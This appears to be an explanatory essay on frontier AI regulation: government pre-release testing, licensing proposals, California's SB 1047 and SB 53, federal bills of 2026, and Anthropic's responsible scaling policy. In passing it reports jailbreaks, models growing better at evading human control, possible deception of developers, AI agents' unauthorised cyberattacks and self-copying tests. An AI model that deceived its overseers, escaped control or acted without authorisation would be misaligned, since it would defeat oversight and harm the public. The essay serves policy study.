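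The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of AI, argued in *Safety first?* that it is hard to judge whether a model has unexpected dangerous capabilities without knowing what data it was trained on. Many evaluators told its researchers that current practices served companies better than the public or regulators. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* added that the British institute's findings are not binding and that institutes in different countries use different methods. An institute that depends on companies' goodwill for access also has a reason to be tactful. Irving told TIME that his team wanted to preserve its relationships with the labs, and that this was hard to avoid when the system was purely voluntary.

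Companies have changed their models because of what government testers found. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving both institutes several early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, a system for spotting and stopping jailbreaks. The testers found a range of vulnerabilities before and after deployment, and Anthropic credited them with helping to strengthen the system. According to *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, published by the Washington think tank CEPA, the UK institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5 that would have let users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed all of them before release. CEPA probably overstates how far a chatbot alone would get anyone towards such a weapon, but the testing would still be a real benefit if its account were only partly true.

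In both examples, however, the company wanted the same thing as the government. No lab wants to be known for helping terrorists, and repairing a filter is much easier than giving up a launch. The critics worry about problems that a company cannot fix in a few days, such as a model that appears to be deceiving its developers. No public case has yet shown how a lab would respond if government testers found such a problem when a competitor was about to launch.

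By December 2025 the UK institute had tested more than 30 frontier models. MLex (2025) reported the institute's finding that breaking through the safeguards took testers 40 times as long as it had two years before. Every model the institute tested was still vulnerable, and models were getting better at evading human control. It is hard to tell how much the testing contributed to the stronger safeguards, because the companies were improving their defences for their own reasons during those years.

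The UK institute's director, Oliver Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, made a different case for testing. In a blog post that TIME quoted, they wrote that evaluations give governments "an empirical basis to decide if, when, and how to intervene". The institute was drawing up capability thresholds that could trigger stricter regulation. On this view, a government cannot regulate a model sensibly if it cannot assess it, and hiring people who can takes years. This is a good argument for having an institute, but the information helps only when a government uses it. That depended on the binding law for the most powerful models that Britain's new Labour government had promised but not yet put before Parliament.

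### From safety to security

Both institutes changed their names in 2025. The British one became the AI Security Institute on 14 February, according to a note on its website, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Earlier in February, US Vice President JD Vance had mocked "hand-wringing about safety" at the AI summit in Paris. The new names reflected that both governments were more comfortable talking about hostile states and criminals than about AI that escapes control, though the British testers continued to measure that risk.

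Both the UK and US governments continued testing. CEPA reported that OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all agreed to share models with the UK institute before deployment. Politico had named two of these companies, along with a third, in 2024. The US administration ended compulsory reporting but kept the voluntary testing that had developed alongside it. In 2026 the Commerce Department announced testing agreements between CAISI and several frontier labs. AI Today's *US officials will safety test major AI models before release*, summarising a BBC report, named Google, Microsoft and xAI.

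### The order of June 2026

The Trump administration then went further because of Anthropic's Mythos, a model so capable at cyberattacks that, in Transformer's view, the case against regulating frontier AI collapsed. Officials drafted an executive order on reviewing such models before release. The White House invited company leaders to a signing ceremony on 21 May 2026 but called it off about three hours beforehand.

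In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, the legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) attributed this largely to a call that morning from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Sacks reportedly passed on an industry worry that voluntary review would become a licensing system and help China catch up. Frazier and Rozenshtein conceded that the draft had drawbacks. A lab that took part could launch up to 90 days later than one that did not, and CAISI might not have the staff to review every model in the queue. But they thought having no agreed process would be worse, because government access would continue through private channels on terms that officials set case by case, and a serious cyberattack would push the White House into improvising.

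Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. Section 3 of the order, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up the following arrangement:

1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations.
2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides how high a model must score to count as a "covered frontier model".
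3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
5. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that the people who run important infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

The 30 days run before the model goes to the trusted partners, which may be well before the public can use it. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, some industry officials had wanted to cut the 90 days in the May draft to 14. BGR found only one other notable change, which added the Commerce Secretary to the officials to be consulted.

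Section 3(c) of the order, like the May draft, rules out using these provisions to create any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit for new models. The order covers only cyber capabilities, leaving out biological weapons and loss of control, which were central to the testing researchers wanted in 2023. It does not specify what should happen if a model is found to be unacceptably dangerous, which Transformer also pointed out. The main safeguard is the head start for defenders. That makes sense for software vulnerabilities, which system owners can patch once they know about them, but it would be much less useful against a new pathogen or a model that worked against its own developer.

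### The reviews of mid-2026

While agencies were still designing the voluntary framework, the government was already reviewing models, using powers the order did not mention. In June Amazon reported that it had found a way to jailbreak a new Anthropic model. The government's concerns eventually led it to impose export controls on Anthropic. According to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, officials and the industry had no agreed measure of how bad a jailbreak had to be to justify intervention. One person familiar with the dispute told Axios that such a measure might have made the export controls unnecessary.

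OpenAI held its own negotiations with the government before the wide release of GPT-5.6. Its chief executive, Altman, called the process "very productive" and expected it to go better next time. The White House insisted that it had neither approved nor disapproved the release, but Axios reported that the government had signaled approval of both companies' latest models before they became widely available. This followed export control threats, licensing requirements and talks with agencies that sometimes disagreed. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, complained of "far too much confusion" about the vetting.

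This put more pressure on a lab than the 2024 agreements ever had, and it came from an administration that had set out to deregulate AI. In practice, officials could make a launch very difficult, but they did so without a published standard that a company could meet. With the same discretion, they could let a company they favoured release a dangerous model. The researchers who asked for testing in 2023 had mostly imagined that expert evaluators would apply known thresholds and that the results would determine the consequences.

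CAISI, the body with the most testing experience, had a budget of $15 million. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do the work assigned to it in Trump's AI plan.

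## Did researchers expect binding law, with licences and penalties?

Many researchers thought that frontier AI would eventually need binding law, because government testers who rely on a company's consent cannot stop it from releasing a model. They much less often predicted that a legislature would pass such a law. The strictest kind under discussion in 2023 was a licence, which would require a company to get a regulator's permission before releasing a frontier model, and perhaps before training one. Researchers worked out in some detail how licensing could operate.

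### The licensing proposals of 2023

The idea of licensing AI reached a wide audience on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman testified before a US Senate subcommittee. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what rules they would make, and Altman proposed an agency that would license any project "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. He also wanted independent audits, and safety tests that a model would have to pass before release, including one for whether it could copy itself out of its developer's control.

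Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, preferred an approach like the Food and Drug Administration's process for approving medicines. A developer would have to argue that a model's benefits outweighed its harms, and qualified outsiders would check the argument before millions of people could use the model. Christina Montgomery of IBM was the only witness to resist a new agency. She wanted existing regulators to set rules for particular uses of AI, with stricter rules for riskier uses. Senator Mazie Hirono doubted that this would be enough, because the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud.

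Altman wanted licences only for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, not for the models of the day. He hoped that open-source developers, researchers and start-ups with less capable models could carry on under lighter rules. He thought a compute threshold would be the easiest way to decide which models needed a licence, but that a list of dangerous abilities, such as helping to create new biological agents, would be more accurate. In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) more cautiously asked the government to consider "a combination of licensing or registration requirements". Registration is a weaker requirement because a company can register a model without waiting for approval.

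The law firm Pillsbury listed senators of both parties as supporters of a federal AI agency at the hearing, including Richard Durbin, Lindsey Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker. In June, the executive director of Georgetown's CSET told a House committee that the country might need a new body to license AI software.

A much more detailed proposal followed in July. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) had 24 authors from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and various universities and think tanks, not all of whom endorsed every claim. They thought regulation needed three parts: a process for setting safety standards, a way for regulators to see what developers were doing, and a way to make developers comply. Licensing was one option for the third part. They considered it justified only for the riskiest activities,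 where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. They warned that requiring licences for the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk. GovAI's summary of the paper, also titled *Frontier AI Regulation*, suggested that a suitable regime "may even include licensing requirements".

Anderljung and colleagues wrote that they expected government involvement to "be required". They were judging what safety would take, and did not forecast that governments would provide it. They did cite two American polls on having a regulator approve certain AI systems in advance, which 52% supported in January 2022 and 70% in April 2023.

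In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a one-page plan for an AI law. The plan, reproduced by AGORA as *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), would require companies developing "sophisticated" general-purpose models to register with an independent oversight body. To get a licence, they would have to maintain programmes for managing risk, testing models before release, governing data and reporting incidents. The body could audit applicants, and state attorneys general might share the power to enforce the rules. People harmed by a model could sue its developer.

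The senators' plan would have required licences for models such as GPT-4, which was already on the market, and for models with high-risk uses such as facial recognition. This went further than either Altman or Anderljung and colleagues had wanted. The plan was also much less specific about the dangers that worried alignment researchers, and did not mention loss of control.

Blumenthal made the clearest forecast, telling a hearing that month, "Make no mistake, there will be regulation" (Senator Blumenthal's office, *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*). Inside Privacy (2023) reported that he hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal ready by the end of the year. Congress never enacted the framework.

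### How a licence would work

Anderljung and colleagues distinguished a licence to release a model widely from a licence to develop one. They doubted that a release licence, the more familiar kind, would be enough. Thieves can steal a model before release. Companies also use new models internally and let paid testers try them, and a company might never release a model, using it instead to develop other products.

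To get a development licence, a company might have to show that it could protect the model from theft, kept registers of risks and incidents, and had assessed the risks of the next training run. *Certified Safe* (2024) describes a full approval process, which starts with a consultation between the regulator and the company about the project. If the project is at the frontier, both prepare for a safe and secure training run, and the company can begin training only once the regulator approves the plan.

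Anderljung and colleagues wanted the developer to test the model during training as well as afterwards, since a run can take several months and a dangerous ability might appear partway through. Some tests would look for dangerous capabilities and others for controllability, meaning how reliably the model does what its developer or user intends. Outside experts would repeat or check the work. The results would then determine how the company could release the model, as in these examples from their paper:

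| Assessed risk | Example of a model | What the developer could do |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that can answer elementary-school biology questions | Release it with no extra restrictions |
| No severe risk found, but much uncertainty | An assistant that reads scientific papers as well as a person but has no new insights | Release it, monitor it closely for perhaps a year, and keep the weights from high-risk parties |
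| Some severe risks, but some safe uses | An assistant that helps to develop vaccines but could also predict which pathogens would escape them | Release it with strong safeguards, such as identity checks on users |
| Severe risks | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | Keep it unreleased and secure, and consider deleting it |

After release, the developer would repeat a lighter version of the assessment, perhaps every three months and before any large update. It would also need to be able to withdraw the model at short notice. A regulator could revoke the licence of a company that broke the rules. Anderljung and colleagues suggested heavier penalties for the worst offenders, such as a company that ignores the regulator's instructions and repeatedly releases models that help cybercriminals do billions of dollars of damage.

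### Drugs, aircraft and nuclear plants

Advocates of licensing often pointed out that governments already license dangerous industries, including air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. The comparison with drugs fits a release licence best, because a company can sell a drug only after proper testing. But a drug is tested on patients with a particular illness and its composition stays the same after approval, whereas a model's users can connect it to new tools or train it further. Anderljung and colleagues expected such techniques to bring out abilities that the original tests had missed. It is also much easier to estimate how often a drug causes a side effect than to estimate the chance that one malicious user among millions will succeed in using a model to make a weapon.

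Aircraft regulation is a precedent for regulating AI development. In the United States, the builder of an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate to test it and must fly it under restrictions, because even a research flight can kill people. The same reasoning applies to an AI model that is dangerous before release. But engineers know far more about why aircraft fail than AI researchers know about why models misbehave, so an aviation inspector has better evidence for a decision than an AI inspector would.

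At the Senate hearing, Graham compared AI to nuclear power, where nobody can build a reactor until a commission licenses it. The comparison works fairly well for a training run, which needs so many chips and so much electricity that a company would struggle to hide it. It works less well for the finished model, since someone with a copy of the weights can run it elsewhere on far fewer chips.

The closest precedent for the weights is probably one Anderljung and colleagues took from biology. Most people in the United States who possess certain dangerous germs or toxins must register with the government, follow rules on handling them and submit to inspections. Like a file of weights, a germ is small and easy to steal or copy, so the rules have to cover everyone who holds it as well as whoever first produced it.

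### Objections to licensing and the replies

A company that asks the government to license its own industry may want to keep competitors out. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that licences could concentrate power in the companies that held them. They also worried about regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, because so much expertise on frontier models is inside the labs. They suggested making the regulator's staff wait before joining a company it regulates, rotating staff, involving many interest groups in rule-making, and helping small developers pay for compliance. Blumenthal and Hawley also wanted strict conflict-of-interest rules.

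If the threshold for licences is high, the objection mostly doesn't apply to start-ups, since few of them train frontier models. It applies more to a company trying to become a frontier developer, which would have to get through licensing while established rivals were already selling their products. A company that can pay for a frontier training run can probably afford the paperwork, so the delay would matter more than the cost.

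Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who were fairly unconcerned about Biden's reporting rule, argued in 2023 that licensing was neither feasible nor effective. They reasoned that as training becomes cheaper, more people can build a model of a given ability, so the government would have to monitor more and more of them. They also warned that if a few licensed companies supplied everyone, a single flaw could spread to many products. They preferred to strengthen society's defences against misuse.

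Anderljung and colleagues accepted part of this. Their proposal assumed that highly capable models would keep needing large resources, and they wrote that if millions of people could build one, governments might do better to regulate how such models are used and defend against attacks. The disagreement is therefore partly about timing. Licensing the newest models could keep a dangerous ability from spreading widely for some years, giving hospitals, software companies and others time to prepare. That would help a good deal if they used the time, but it would not stop the ability from spreading permanently.

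Neel Guha and his co-authors, mostly at Stanford, examined proposals for disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. They doubted that the technical methods were ready or that government agencies had the expertise to apply them. This is an especially serious problem for licensing, because the regulator has to approve or refuse. If it insisted on proof that a model had no dangerous abilities, which tests cannot supply, the licence would amount to a ban. If it accepted whatever tests existed, companies could present its approval as better evidence of safety than it was.

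*Certified Safe* lists much the same difficulties, including how to set conditions that are both achievable and comprehensive and how to show that a model meets them, but concludes that none seems insurmountable. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) proposes a way to begin regulating without good tests. Lawmakers would first require developers to follow broad principles under close supervision, and regulators would write more specific rules as they learned what worked. This is more practical than waiting for a complete set of tests, but it relies heavily on the judgement of officials, and labs can spend more on staff than regulators can.

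Licensing also conflicts with releasing open models, whose weights anyone can download. A regulator can revoke a developer's permission to sell access to a model that runs on the developer's computers, but it cannot recall copies that thousands of people have downloaded. Anderljung and colleagues advised developers not to release weights openly until doing so appeared sufficiently safe. Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advises the US government, went further, telling Congress that the government should be able to stop the free sharing of models above a certain size and capability. Altman promised at the hearing that licensing would spare the open-source community, but he could do so only because open models were then well behind the frontier. If they caught up, a licensing law would have to restrict them or exempt the most dangerous models.

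Companies might also move to countries with looser rules. Anderljung and colleagues proposed applying a country's rules to any model that people there could use, wherever the company was based, because companies want access to large markets. This would not cover a model that a company trained abroad and used only internally.

They also warned that officials could abuse the power to block a model, either for narrow political ends or on behalf of an authoritarian regime. The improvised reviews of mid-2026, when the White House pressed Anthropic and OpenAI without published standards, gave some support to this worry. The reviews also gave some support to licensing, since a licensing law would at least have set out what the companies had to show and where they could appeal.

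### SB 1047

The first serious American attempt to pass a binding law on frontier safety was California's SB 1047, introduced in February 2024 by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. Developers would have decided for themselves whether a model was safe to release, without needing a licence, and the state could have taken them to court if they were careless.

The final version of the bill applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million, and to some models made by further training one of these. It was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a chemical or biological weapon, or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. These harms could result from misuse or from a model acting with little human supervision.

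Before training began, a developer would have had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety plan. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. From 2026 it would have needed an independent audit every year. It would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general, and could not have punished employees who raised concerns.

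The attorney general could have sued a developer for breaking these rules. If the violation caused death, injury or damage to property, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. The richest labs could have afforded this, so the risk of lawsuits and court orders was probably the stronger deterrent.

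Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, and the Center for AI Safety's political arm sponsored it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did many investors and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models, although Congress was not close to passing such a bill. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, noted that in fifteen months Altman had gone from telling the Senate that regulation was "essential" to lobbying against what the institute considered a minor safety provision. Calling it minor understates the bill, which would have exposed developers to lawsuits and required them to hold back unsafe models. But the companies had publicly asked for something stricter the year before.

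Eight Democratic members of Congress also wrote to Governor Newsom, worried about the bill's effect on California's innovation economy. Because Newsom was a Democrat too, their letter meant he could veto the bill without breaking with his party.

In July, Anthropic declined to support the bill unless Wiener amended it. It wanted the state to hold companies responsible for disasters, and objected to the state enforcing detailed safety practices before any harm had occurred. Wiener accepted several of its suggestions in August. He dropped a proposed new agency for frontier models and narrowed the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm. On 21 August, Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic was not certain of this. AI Now said Anthropic was dragging its feet. Anthropic's hesitation weakened the argument that a responsible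 lab could easily accept the bill, though no other leading lab gave it as much support.

California's legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a company used a model in a high-risk setting. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe to act.

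His first point has some merit, since defenders of compute thresholds admit that the thresholds are an imperfect measure of danger. But a bill that met his objection would have covered many more companies, including the small firms whose burdens most worried the bill's opponents. He did not explain why covering the largest models first would be worse than covering none. According to AI Now, he was under immense pressure when he made the decision.

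### What the state laws kept

Newsom asked a group of experts, including Li, to advise on what California should do instead. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but put most of its duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and describe their assessments of those risks when they release a new model. Developers must also report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and the law protects employees who report dangers.

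In SB 53, Wiener left out SB 1047's ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, its shutdown requirement and its yearly audit. The new law in effect regulates what companies disclose rather than what they release. A company must publish a plan and follow it, but the plan can be weak. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's. The signed law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, sets up an office to oversee them, and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It was due to take effect on 1 January 2027.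 Illinois legislators also took up the subject in SB 315.

The state laws met part of what researchers expected. By the end of 2025, two large states had passed binding rules for frontier developers, with penalties, but neither state could stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

### The federal bills of 2026

The labs had become less keen on regulation by the time Congress took it up seriously. Fortune (2025) contrasted Altman's 2023 testimony with his return to the Senate in May 2025, when he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". But after AI agents carried out unauthorised cyberattacks in 2026, members of both parties drafted bills that would let the government stop a model.

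In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report on talks between the Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Thune was the majority leader and Cruz chaired the committee responsible for the Commerce Department, so the talks had more political weight than the 2023 framework. Their draft would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators had not settled how much power the government would hold or who would run the safety tests.

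Josh Gottheimer, the Democratic congressman who had complained about the government's vetting of models that summer, introduced the American AI Security Act with the Republican Mike Lawler on 10 November. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the bill would require a developer to give the NSA a new model before release, along with information on its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, and possibly 30 more, to check whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead.

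Of the bills, this one comes closest to the release licence that researchers described in 2023, although its sponsors do not call it a licence. Its deadline protects companies from endless delay, but an understaffed agency could let a dangerous model through by failing to finish the review in time. As MeriTalk describes it, the review would not cover loss of control. Trump's June 2026 order ruled out using its voluntary framework to require licences, so a mandatory review would have to come from Congress.

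Anthropic wrote its own bill and shared it privately with members of Congress. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, describes the draft and the framework behind it. The framework covers companies that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would have to test their models, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Registered outside evaluators would review each developer regularly and would have to report an imminent danger within 72 hours.

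Under this draft, only the Commerce Department could try to stop a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C. The judge could act only if a disaster was foreseeable and close at hand, with damage above $1 billion or more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. This protects companies well against officials acting on a whim, which was a real problem in mid-2026. But it reverses the burden of proof in a licence. A drug's developer has to show that the drug is safe, whereas here the government would have to show that the model was dangerous, using tests that often cannot settle the question. Baker Botts noted that none of the incidents the labs had recently disclosed had caused damage or deaths on the scale the draft requires.

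Congress was also considering other bills. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in June. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use in an emergency. Because it covers internal use, it would apply at a stage that testing shortly before release misses. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would bar the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until Congress set up an agency to protect the public. This is much closer to the pause letter's proposal than to licensing.

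| Proposal | Who could stop a model | Grounds | Status by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate draft | The federal government, subject to challenge in court | The government judges the model unsafe | Not enacted; senators were still negotiating its terms in September |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA, through its recommendations | Serious cyber threats, or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons | Introduced on 10 November and sent to two House committees |
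| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or 50 people killed or seriously injured | A private draft |
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | Imminent catastrophic risk | Introduced in June; a Democratic co-author was revising it |

### The November elections

On 3 November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the margins as at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. That is strong evidence of public concern, but the question combined AI with data centres, which many voters dislike because of electricity bills and water use. The poll does not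 show that a majority wanted the government to block dangerous models.

Any bill that Congress does not pass before the new members take office in January lapses, so Gottheimer and Lawler would have to reintroduce theirs. With the change of majority, Thune and Cruz will lose the positions that gave the Senate draft much of its weight. Politico reported, according to Lau and colleagues, that the Democrat Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not yet agreed to her changes. Her version would add rules on AI systems that help to build their successors with little human involvement. Anthropic's draft has no sponsor to lose, and parts of it could reappear in someone else's bill.

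Democrats still cannot pass a law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so they would have to win over four Republicans. Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry, and overriding his veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Even if every Democrat voted in favour, an override would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republicans in the House. Some Republicans have sponsored bills of this kind, so an override is possible, but a law that Trump is willing to sign seems more likely.

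AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that there was no clear consensus on which ideas a final law might include. Nat Purser, of an institute that campaigns for mandatory audits of frontier developers, was more hopeful about federal regulation than she had been a year earlier, because the public was paying attention and states were passing their own laws.

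Lawmakers also had not agreed whether a federal law should override those state laws. The Senate draft would override them, and Anthropic's draft would override some state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Trahan's version of the FRONTIER Act would override only the weaker state rules. If Congress overrode the state laws and the federal power to block a model proved too narrow to use, frontier developers could end up less restrained than before.

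## Why did company scaling policies depend on later regulation?

In September 2023, the month Blumenthal and Hawley released their plan for licences, Anthropic published a responsible scaling policy (RSP), in which it promised to stop training more powerful models whenever its safeguards fell behind what those models could do. A company can write such a policy in a few months without waiting for Congress, but the policy binds only that company. The people who designed these policies knew this and expected governments to extend the limits to everyone else.

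### How Anthropic's first policy worked

Anthropic (2023) based its scheme loosely on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, which require stronger precautions for deadlier germs. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) by what they could do, and gave each level two sets of safeguards. Containment measures apply as soon as a model exists and mainly protect it from theft. Deployment measures apply when customers or the company's staff use it.

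| Level | What a model can do | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing that could cause a catastrophe, like a chess program | None |
| ASL-2 | Give some dangerous information, but too unreliably to be of much use. Anthropic put its best model at the time, Claude 2, here | Security against opportunistic thieves, training to refuse harmful requests, and tests for signs of ASL-3 |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raise the risk of a catastrophic attack, or show early signs of being able to copy itself | Security that non-state attackers are unlikely to defeat and that states can defeat only at significant expense. No release until expert testers fail to get seriously dangerous help from the model |
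| ASL-4 and above | To be defined later | To be defined later |

Under Anthropic's policy, a model with the relevant dangerous ability counted as ASL-3 even if its developers had trained it to refuse to use that ability. This was because anyone who stole the weights could almost certainly undo the training for less than 1% of what the model had cost to train. Anthropic measured added risk against a world with search engines and textbooks but no advanced AI. It would not move a model to a lower level just because competitors' models were equally dangerous, since that could start a race to the bottom.

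The procedure had these steps:

1. Before a training run, staff forecast what the new model will be able to do.
2. They test for signs of the next level each time the model's "effective compute" has grown fourfold, even in the middle of training. They also test every three months, because new tools and further training can improve a finished model.
3. If the model shows no warning signs, training continues.
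4. If it does, and the containment measures for the next level are ready, the company activates them and training continues.
5. If they are not ready, training stops while staff check whether the test was too sensitive. If it was, they write a better one and update the policy. If the model really is close to the next level, training resumes only after the company has defined that level and put its containment measures in place.
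6. If the model has already reached the next level, the company locks down the weights at once, and its leaders decide whether to delete them.

Effective compute is roughly the computation that a model of the same ability would have needed without any improvements in training technique, so a better algorithm raises it just as extra chips would. Anthropic aimed to set its warning signs at about a sixth of the effective compute at which it expected danger. If the warning signs appear at 100 units and the danger starts at 600, a model tested at 99 units shows no signs, and the next test comes at 396, four times as much. That test detects the signs, and training could continue to about 1.5 times that level before the model became dangerous, which gives staff time to finish their work.

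This margin is reliable only if dangerous abilities grow fairly smoothly. In *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, Amodei (2023) told the governments at Bletchley that AI improves predictably in general, but that it is very hard to predict when it will acquire a specific skill. He asked them to imagine that each new model of car might suddenly develop a dangerous power, such as a rocket boost.

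Anthropic's main promise was to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for the level it was reaching. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, during which customers would keep the models they already had. The company's board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a panel with no financial stake in Anthropic. Anthropic expected most changes to be small. It expected to loosen the policy substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state training AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only after consulting governments.

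The largest gap in Anthropic's policy was that it did not yet define ASL-4, the level at which loss of control would become a serious risk. Anthropic promised to define it before first training an ASL-3 model. In the dialogue *What’s up with “Responsible Scaling Policies”?*, one participant called the policy "basically an RSP IOU on the most important questions". Paul Christiano was more positive, and thought the ASL-3 tests would very probably trigger before an irreversible catastrophe. But he expected the safeguards for ASL-4 to need new science, and he wanted someone other than Anthropic's board to oversee changes to the policy.

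### What the designers said about regulation in 2023

Christiano, Karnofsky and METR, then called ARC Evals, had worked out the general idea of scaling policies before Anthropic adopted it. METR wanted a policy to specify which abilities would be too dangerous, which protections were needed, how the company would test its models, what it would do if protections fell behind, and how outsiders could check that it was following the policy.

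METR wrote that it did not intend these policies as a substitute for regulation, "now or in the future". It revised that passage a month after publication because readers, evidently including some sympathetic ones, worried that METR seemed to be offering company promises in place of laws.

METR's suggested escape clause also depended on governments. If a careful company slowed down, careless ones might overtake it. METR therefore suggested that a company could, in some circumstances, continue its work if its competitors' work posed an unacceptable risk and it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The company would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe, which would help only if someone had the power to act on that information. It would also have to keep working with governments on immediate limits for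 every developer.

Amodei described RSPs at Bletchley as "not intended as a substitute for regulation, but rather a prototype for it". He didn't want governments to copy Anthropic's policy into law, since it was a first attempt and probably flawed. He hoped they would combine the best parts of several companies' policies into a system of tests and audits with proper oversight.

Christiano wrote that he would have had significant reservations about company scaling policies if he had thought they would make regulation harder. He believed they would make it easier by giving officials working examples and making serious precautions seem normal. He thought the public should demand more safety than companies were likely to volunteer, and that a sufficiently competent state would already be regulating. He also admitted that a tenfold cut in risk might not be enough. If a 1% risk of extinction remained,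 people could reasonably object to calling the companies "responsible".

Karnofsky considered the danger that governments would treat RSPs as sufficient. With strong political support for regulation, he expected lawmakers to take the companies' policies as a minimum and go further. With little support, he thought industry standards with conditional pauses would still be a major improvement. His argument took the level of political support as given, but a commenter on Christiano's post objected that the policies could themselves reduce it by creating an impression of safety, so that governments would see less need to act.

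### The expected path from policy to law

In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who helped draft the company's policy, gave the fullest account of how scaling policies were supposed to lead to regulation. Together, his post and METR's describe four steps: companies adopt policies, the policies converge on common thresholds, models cross those thresholds and make the danger visible, and governments turn the policies into law.

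Hubinger thought the first step was realistic because the strictest conditions applied only to future models, and companies and governments give up possible future benefits more readily than ones they already have. Anthropic was the only lab with a policy when he wrote, but he had heard positive signals from others.

METR hoped that more than one developer would have a reasonably strong policy within a few months. Outsiders would then compare and criticise the policies while the companies learned from following their own. Eventually, regulators would have tested procedures to start from and experienced people to hire.

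Anthropic hoped that crossing a threshold would produce persuasive evidence. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had planned to add its own safeguards when a model became able, for example, to help with all stages of making a biological weapon, and then to use what it had learned to urge other companies and governments to act.

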